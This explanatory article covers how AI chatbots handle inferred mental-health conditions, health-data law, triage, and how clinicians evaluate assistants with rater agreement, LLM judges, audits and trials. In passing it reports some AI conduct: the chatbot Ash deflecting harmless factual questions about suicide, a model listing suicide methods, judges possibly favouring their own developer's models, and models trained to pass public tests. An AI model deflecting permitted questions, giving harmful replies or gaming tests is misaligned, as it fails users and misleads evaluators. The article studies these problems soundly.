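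Clinicians who read the same conversations listed the reported diagnosis less often than the chatbot did. They couldn't ask the patient their own questions, so the comparison tested diagnosis from transcripts, which isn't how most doctors work. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis. The accuracy figures would leave out anyone who trusted a mistaken suggestion and never saw a doctor.

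Asking questions can elicit the information that Bean's participants failed to give the model. Breda and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the five suggestions or chose the right kind of care, so information may still be lost between the model's answer and the user's decision.

### Private inferences and health data

An assistant can't avoid forming an impression of the user, and it needn't announce every change of tone. But it should explain itself when acting on an inference disadvantages the user. If it hesitates to help our user apply for another credit card, it can say it is worried because they have slept about twelve hours in four nights and are spending quickly. This reason is true, the user can check it, and it doesn't require a diagnosis. If the user then asks whether the assistant suspects an illness, it should answer honestly, because steering someone based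 on a suspicion and then denying that suspicion would be manipulation.

An inferred condition can legally count as health data even if the user never named it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines health data as personal data that reveals information about someone's physical or mental health. It generally bars companies from processing such data without explicit consent or another specific justification. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can be sensitive even if it reveals a protected fact only indirectly. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to consumer chatbots. But Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 expressly covers health information that a company infers with algorithms.

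SymptomAI shows how useful inferred diagnoses can be to a company. Breda and colleagues treated the chatbot's top suggestion as a label for all 13,917 participants, including the large majority who had reported no diagnosis. They compared nearly 400 conditions with more than 500,000 days of data from wearable devices, and found clear changes around respiratory infections. They suggest that such signals could one day prompt the chatbot to start a conversation. The researchers withheld the raw wearable data because they couldn't fully anonymise some of it. Their participants had consented to research, but someone who mentions three hours' sleep while writing an email has not given that consent.

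A suspicion that affects one reply and then disappears can do only limited harm. A stored note that reads "possible mania" could bias later conversations, leak in a breach or come up in a custody case. If a product keeps notes, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries, it would be safer to record what the user reported than what the model inferred. A note that reads "said they had slept three hours a night" remains true even if the cause turns out to be a thyroid problem.

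### When the user doesn't think anything is wrong

Clinicians use the word **insight** for a patient's awareness of being ill, and people in a manic or psychotic episode often lack it. This weakens conditional advice, which otherwise suits a cautious assistant, because someone who feels better than ever won't think "See a doctor if you feel unwell" applies to them. A condition based on facts works better: "If you've slept this little for several nights and aren't tired, a doctor should see you today, even if you feel great." The user may still ignore this advice, but it applies whether or not they believe they are ill.

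Naming the condition early may backfire with such a user. They might hear "mania" as an attempt to hold them back, and open a new chat that contains only the email. A person who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts could decide that the assistant is part of the plot. The assistant should probably begin with facts these users already accept, such as their hours of sleep and card balance, and suggest that they show the plan to someone who knows them before spending more. It can still mention mania when explaining why they should see a doctor.

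Vitiello and colleagues make a related argument about adolescents whom clinicians consider at high risk of psychosis. No specific treatment has consistently prevented psychosis in this group better than supportive care or monitoring, and little is known about how the label affects them. The researchers recommend paying more attention to how well these adolescents cope with daily life. An assistant that told a suspicious, withdrawn teenager about "psychosis risk" would be giving them a frightening label of uncertain benefit, when asking about school and friends could lead to the same referral.

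### Can triage do without diagnosis?

An assistant can usually advise on how urgently someone needs care without naming a condition. A user who is hardly sleeping, feels invincible and is spending heavily should see a clinician the same day, whether the cause is mania, a drug or a thyroid problem. If they are about to drive through the night, the danger is immediate whatever the cause. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (2026) calls self-diagnosis "not particularly useful".

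Bean's results also suggest that naming a condition and choosing the right level of care are separate skills. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming a relevant condition and the worst at choosing the level of care. The scoring exaggerates the gap between the two tasks, because any one of several conditions counted as correct but only one level of care did. Even so, an assistant that can name the illness may still give bad advice about what care to seek.

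Vitiello and colleagues write that self-harm calls for help regardless of the accompanying diagnosis. They examined the records of 386 young people admitted to a psychiatric unit in Turin after suicide attempts. The most lethal attempts occurred in a very small group who had either a substance abuse problem or no psychiatric diagnosis. An assistant that waited for signs of depression before taking suicidal statements seriously could miss people in that group.

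But triage depends on diagnostic knowledge. A nurse asks whether a headache came on suddenly because a sudden one may mean bleeding in the brain. The two people who got opposite advice from GPT-4o differed on this point. Whoever writes the questions has to know which conditions are dangerous and how they first appear, even if the assistant never names one to the user.

An existing diagnosis can change the urgency too. If our user has bipolar disorder and stopped taking lithium last month, a doctor would worry much more about the same four nights. The assistant can ask whether a doctor has ever given them a diagnosis or prescribed medicine for their mood, so that it relies on a clinician's judgement instead of making its own diagnosis.

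## How clinicians can test an assistant's behaviour

A developer can tell an assistant to ask about lithium, or to ask someone who says they "can't keep doing this" whether they are thinking about suicide. Clinicians can test whether the assistant asks, and whether its next reply fits the person's answer. They can also monitor real conversations, which is a separate task with different limits.

### Evaluating a model or supervising a conversation

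Evaluators read a model's replies, often to invented users, and their findings can change the next version. They may work before a release or review samples of real chats afterwards. No user is waiting, so they can reread a reply and argue about it.

Supervisors follow conversations while the user may still be in danger and can step in. Staff did this in the Therabot trial, licensed clinicians do it for Kai, and OpenAI's Trusted Contact reviewers do a narrower version.

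When a company says clinicians reviewed its assistant, it may mean only that they evaluated its replies. The psychiatrists and psychologists who worked with OpenAI in 2025 reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations to compare models. This work did not put them in contact with users.

Supervision is hard to scale. The illustrative detector with 99% specificity flags 11,335 of every million users, so it would flag about 13.6 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 28,000 full-time clinicians. Staff can read everything in a trial with 200 participants, but a product of ChatGPT's size needs software to choose which conversations a person sees. Evaluators then have to test that software as well as the assistant's replies.

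### One evaluation, step by step

A team of clinicians testing how an assistant handles hints of suicide would first define the behaviour they want, in words that two independent readers would apply the same way. For example, a reader can mark "asks directly about suicide within two replies of the first hint" as present or absent, whereas "responds with care" is too vague.

This first step can decide much of the dispute before anyone tests a model. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its scoring guide gives the worst rating to a chatbot that doesn't clarify whether a user in possible danger is safe or suicidal, or that diagnoses the user. An assistant would therefore fail if it never asked about suicide or if it told users they were manic. The guide is closest to the middle view, so a high score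 shows that an assistant follows that view well, but not that the view is right.

Next the team writes test cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) used three levels of severity and three levels of how openly the user described the problem. A set like this includes serious cases where the user only hints at the problem, which assistants tend to miss. The team also needs cases where the user is in no danger, like 10 of the 100 invented users in VERA-MH. Otherwise an assistant that treated every sad remark as an emergency could get full marks.

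The team then collects several replies to each case, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. The team should record the date, the exact model version, and whether it used the consumer app or a developer interface. VERA-MH scores only the model's text, so it leaves out banners and any human who might step in.

At least two clinicians should then rate each reply independently, without knowing which model wrote it. Otherwise, a clinician who expects one company's model to be careless may find carelessness in its replies. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, a 2025 benchmark, three people with psychiatric training rated replies from nine models and a human in 1,000 conversations, with every source hidden.

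The team measures agreement before the raters discuss their ratings, because discussion would make them look more consistent than they were. The team can then settle disputes. If two raters read a rule differently, the team should rewrite the rule. If both understood it and still disagree, the team can take a majority vote or call in a third rater, as Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did in *Beyond Simulations*. The team should still publish the original disagreement.

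Clinicians can't read every reply from every new model, so most teams use another model as an automated judge. They give it the same scoring guide and check its ratings against the clinicians' ratings of the same replies. OpenAI's process also includes retraining the model on what the tests found and then measuring it again, a step outsiders can't take.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who rated replies by tossing coins would agree half the time. **Kappa** (κ) corrects for this:

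κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

In the triage study of 15 chatbots, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that pairs of clinicians chose the same level of urgency 63.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.502. These two figures imply that chance agreement was about 26%:

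(0.631 − 0.259) ÷ (1 − 0.259) ≈ 0.502

Raters who guessed evenly among four levels would agree 25% of the time, so 26% is about what one would expect from guessing. The clinicians' agreement was roughly halfway between that level and perfect agreement.

OpenAI reports that its experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The experts had only two options, so they would agree more often by chance, which makes these figures hard to compare with 63.1%. OpenAI doesn't publish a kappa for these ratings or the share of replies that experts found desirable. The table shows what kappa would be for different shares, assuming each expert found the same share desirable.

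| Share of replies rated desirable | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

After the correction, OpenAI's experts may have agreed less than the clinicians in the triage study. OpenAI itself calls their reliability "fair".

Kappa has weaknesses too. In its basic form, a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 counts as much as one between levels 1 and 4. It can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every reply is good. If two raters each approve 95% of replies and agree on 94%, kappa is only about 0.37. It measures only whether raters agree, so clinicians who had all learned the same mistake could score a perfect 1.

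### When experts differ

Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 without knowing which model had written each one. The psychiatrists had trained together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed scales, but they agreed poorly on all eight qualities they rated. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from differences between the raters and from error. This percentage also falls when replies are similar in quality, as these may well have been, since they came from four leading developers' models.

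The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and hallucinations than about replies on ADHD, though the difference was only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. They disagreed most about whether a reply was clear enough about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 for clarity on this point, and another gave 163 of those replies a 2.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. The first was satisfied with any reply that couldn't hurt someone. The second worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third expected replies to consider the user's culture and gave the strictest ratings. Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training would not remove such differences, and that averaging the ratings produces a standard nobody holds. For example, if one psychiatrist rates a reply 4 and another rates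 it 2, the average is 3, which neither thought was right.

The clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed far more often than Jafari's psychiatrists. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians reached 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. They answered narrow questions about what the chatbot had done, such as whether it had given a specific crisis service, while Jafari's psychiatrists rated broad qualities like empathy. But the six also received feedback during the study and worked for the same company, and Bentley and colleagues accept that the shared employer may have raised the figure. Even so, when two of the six disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst.

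Clinicians can test a model against their own judgements even when they disagree with each other. In the triage study, at least three-quarters of the raters chose the same level for 62 of the 112 vignettes. On these "clear" cases, a model that chose another level was wrong by the clinicians' standard. On another 48, nearly all the ratings fell on two neighbouring levels, and Weilnhammer and colleagues accepted either. They dropped the last two vignettes from this analysis. This method seems fair because it penalises a model only for answers outside the range of clinical opinion.

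The method works for urgency because urgency levels have an order. It is harder to apply to a choice between asking six questions and asking one. A developer can still treat some replies, such as one that explains how to attempt suicide, as failures under any of the three psychiatrists' approaches. For other replies, the developer has to choose an approach and publish it, so that a clinician who disagrees can see what the model was supposed to do.

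### How far to trust an automated judge

VERA-MH's automated judge, GPT-4o in the main analysis, had an agreement of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority rating, slightly above the clinicians' 0.77 agreement with each other. This doesn't make the judge a better rater than the clinicians, because a majority vote removes some individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than any one person. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater among the clinicians, agreement was 0.76.

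The judge's mistakes matter more than its average performance. In 106 cases, a majority of clinicians rated the potential for harm as high. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tested as judges caught between 77% and 85% of these cases. A judge that misses about one serious fault in five can help a developer compare two versions of an assistant, but it can't show that either is safe.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users who tried to provoke harmful replies. Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample. The correlation between a clinician and the automated judge was 0.49, and between two clinicians it was 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but matching a clinician is a low standard because neither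 was very reliable.

A judge may also favour models from its own developer. In this test, Claude models played the users and judged the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the safest score for concerning behaviour, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Sonnet's score rose to 1.90. That is still below the next-best model's 3.02, but GPT-5 had not rescored the other models, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

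Finally, an LLM judge can only be as good as the human ratings it is meant to reproduce. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) evaluates replies to users with psychosis using criteria that psychiatrists and psychologists helped write, but the people who rated the replies were not specialists. Agreement with these raters shows that the judge applies the clinical criteria as careful lay readers do.

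### Four tests and who ran them

VERA-MH belongs to the mental health company Spring Health, which paid for the validation study and employed its raters. All the study's authors hold shares in the company. The study of OLMo came from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, and its therapists were volunteers. Axios reports that leading AI developers pay Mpathic, a for-profit company, for advice, and GeekWire reports that Mpathic raised $15 million from investors in 2025. *Beyond Simulations* has six authors, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, which audited its own mental health chatbot, Ash.

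| Test | Material | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH validation | 90 simulated conversations with three chatbots | Six clinicians, three per conversation, and automated judges | 0.77 among clinicians (alpha) |
| OLMo study | 829 replies from one open model | 43 therapists and trainees, one per reply | Not measured for these raters |
| Mpathic's suicide benchmark | 300 role plays with six models | Trained clinicians | No figure in the press coverage |
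| Slingshot's audit | 20,000 real conversations with Ash | An automated judge, then two psychologists for doubtful cases | 97% of reviewed cases |

Slingshot's 97% agreement isn't comparable to VERA-MH's 0.77, because the 97% is a raw percentage from cases that were often easy to classify, while the 0.77 is adjusted for chance agreement.

The VERA-MH study shows that a test can identify a specific failure for developers to fix. The chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3) almost always noticed possible suicide risk, but in 53% of the clinicians' ratings of the next step, they had failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. The simulated users were less convincing. They were as open or guarded as instructed in only 37% of the clinicians' ratings. The newer version of the test has 100 simulated users instead of 10 and costs about $220 to run on a model, but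 clinicians have yet to validate it as they did the first.

Judd and colleagues had therapists play the users in the OLMo study, which made the messages more natural. The therapists put prepared statements into their own words, and each statement revealed one risk factor. The researchers shuffled the order of the risk factors for each of five fictional clients to separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of any one disclosure. By the seventh message, the model was 16% as likely to invite the client to keep talking as it had been at the start. It nearly always expressed empathy but pointed to a specific service in only 41% of replies.

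A weakness of this design is that only the therapist who wrote a message rated the reply. The researchers chose this to get more replies, and they adjusted for raters who were generally strict or lenient. Other clinicians had earlier reached a kappa of 0.73 with the same five criteria, so people can apply them consistently, but we can't tell from that result whether these 43 therapists did.

Mpathic also relied on people. Its clinicians designed the conversations and scored the replies, and they could credit a reply for its helpful parts and mark it down for its harmful ones. This is useful for replies like one GeekWire describes, in which a model listed suicide methods while reassuring the user that merely thinking about them was "no issue". The reassurance might have scored highly if the clinicians had judged only tone. Mpathic has a commercial reason to find that models are improving but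 still need work, because it sells that work. Its commercial interest does not explain its ranking of the models as easily.

Slingshot's audit is the only one of the four that used real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to let researchers use their de-identified transcripts. An automated judge checked each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and flagged 800. Ash's crisis classifier had already caught 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the rest and found real risk in 80. Ash had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80, but not in the other three, which concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. Those three failures are 0.38% of flagged conversations, or 0.015% of all conversations.

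The researchers call this a lower bound because nobody read the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. They also made the second batch easier to pass, since a conversation counted if it was flagged in one of four readings in September but needed three flags in December. The team could have checked the judge by having psychologists read 1,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random. If the psychologists had found no missed cases, the team could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged conversations were missed cases, which would still allow for up to 58 among the 19,200.

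The audit also counted only missing crisis resources, so it can't show how often Ash raised the alarm needlessly. Another of Slingshot's tests suggests Ash may be overcautious. It used questions about suicide that clinicians considered very low-risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. Three GPT-5 models answered them every time, while Ash answered directly about 5% of the time. An assistant that deflects every question will rarely say anything dangerous, but it will also be of little use to a student writing an essay on suicide.

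### From vignettes to trials

These methods work best in sequence, starting with the cheapest and safest. Vignettes come first because a researcher can change one fact and see whether the advice changes. They test whether a model can recognise an emergency when given all the facts, but not whether it would obtain them itself. The answer format can also affect the result.

Simulated conversations test whether the assistant asks questions and remains careful. In the 810 conversations with simulated users, concerning behaviour increased as the conversation went on, which a single-message test could not have shown. But simulated users lie, fall asleep or open a new chat only if a researcher has thought to include it. Bean and colleagues also found that results with simulated patients did not reliably predict how real people fared.

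Audits of real use show what people write, including things few test writers would have thought of. One Ash user invented a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed it, but the model decoded the message and gave crisis resources. Audits cover only the chat, so they can show how many users received a number to call, but not how many called or what they would have done after a different reply.

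Only a randomised trial can answer that last question. Researchers could assign one group of users to an assistant that asks the Columbia questions and another to one that gives conditional advice, then count how many people in each group reached care and how many harmed themselves. The size of the trial depends largely on which outcome they choose. The figures below use invented rates and the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect).

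| Outcome | First assistant | Second assistant | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached care within a month | 20% | 25% | About 1,100 |
| Self-harm within three months | 1% | 0.8% | About 35,000 |
| Death by suicide within a year | 0.05% | 0.04% | About 700,000 |

A university could run the first of these trials. The second would need a large developer's cooperation, and the third is probably out of reach because researchers would have to follow 1.4 million people for a year. Reaching care is therefore the most practical main outcome, but it is only a substitute for what people care about. A protocol could send more people to emergency departments without preventing any self-harm and still be judged a success in the smaller trial.

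### Trials with people at risk

Researchers can run a trial comparing two responses when clinicians don't know which is better, provided that both groups get crisis contacts and anyone in immediate danger gets more help. The disagreement over triage protocols is the kind of uncertainty that would justify such a trial.

Consent is harder to get because someone who has just written that they want to die is in a bad position to weigh a consent form, and the form may drive them away. A developer could instead invite users to join while they are well. But these volunteers might be calmer and more trusting than the users who most need help, so the results might not apply to everyone.

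Safety monitoring can change what a trial measures. If staff read every message and call anyone who seems to be in danger, the trial tests an assistant backed by a clinical team, which most users will never have. Without this monitoring, the researchers may learn of a death they could have prevented. A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance when staff will intervene, apply the same rule to both groups, and count each intervention as an outcome. An independent committee could also review the results as they arrive and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

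Results from follow-up surveys can also be misleading, because the people who stop answering may be those who did worst, as may have happened in the Chinese hotline study. With participants' permission, researchers could check hospital and death records instead.

### Results that expire

By the time a trial has recruited for a year and followed people for three months, the model it tested may no longer be available. Even quick studies can lose access to a model. Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their main triage tests in March 2026. In August, they tried to repeat 17 tests that had failed for technical reasons, but could not repeat six of them because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they used.

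A newer version of a model can be less safe than the one it replaces. Stamatis and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-5 the same ten risky prompts about suicide and self-harm, 100 times each. GPT-5 gave a harmful reply 12% of the time, GPT-5.1 44% and GPT-5.2 29%. With only ten prompts, different results on one or two could change these figures a lot, and Slingshot has an interest in making general-purpose models look risky. Still, clinicians could not have predicted GPT-5.1's higher rate from a good result for GPT-5.

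The tests change as well. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its definitions and tools will develop. Belli and colleagues use models as simulated users and judges, and point out that the models' developers can alter them without notice. A chatbot's score could then rise or fall even though the chatbot had stayed the same. Researchers can detect this by keeping a set of old replies that clinicians have rated and having the judge rescore them each time they run the test.

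Developers can also train a model to pass a public test. VERA-MH generates new conversations for each run, but its 100 invented users are public, so a model could learn to handle only those users. An independent evaluator could keep some cases secret and replace them once developers have seen them.

A trial's findings about a way of responding are the most likely to stay useful. Suppose a trial found that asking directly about suicide got more people into care than conditional advice did. That result would depend less on the model than on how people react to the question. When a developer released a new version, clinicians would not need to repeat the trial immediately. They could run a test like VERA-MH to check whether the model still asked the question, and rate a fresh sample of real conversations. They would need a new trial if people's reactions might have changed, for example because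 the assistant now spoke aloud or could call a relative.
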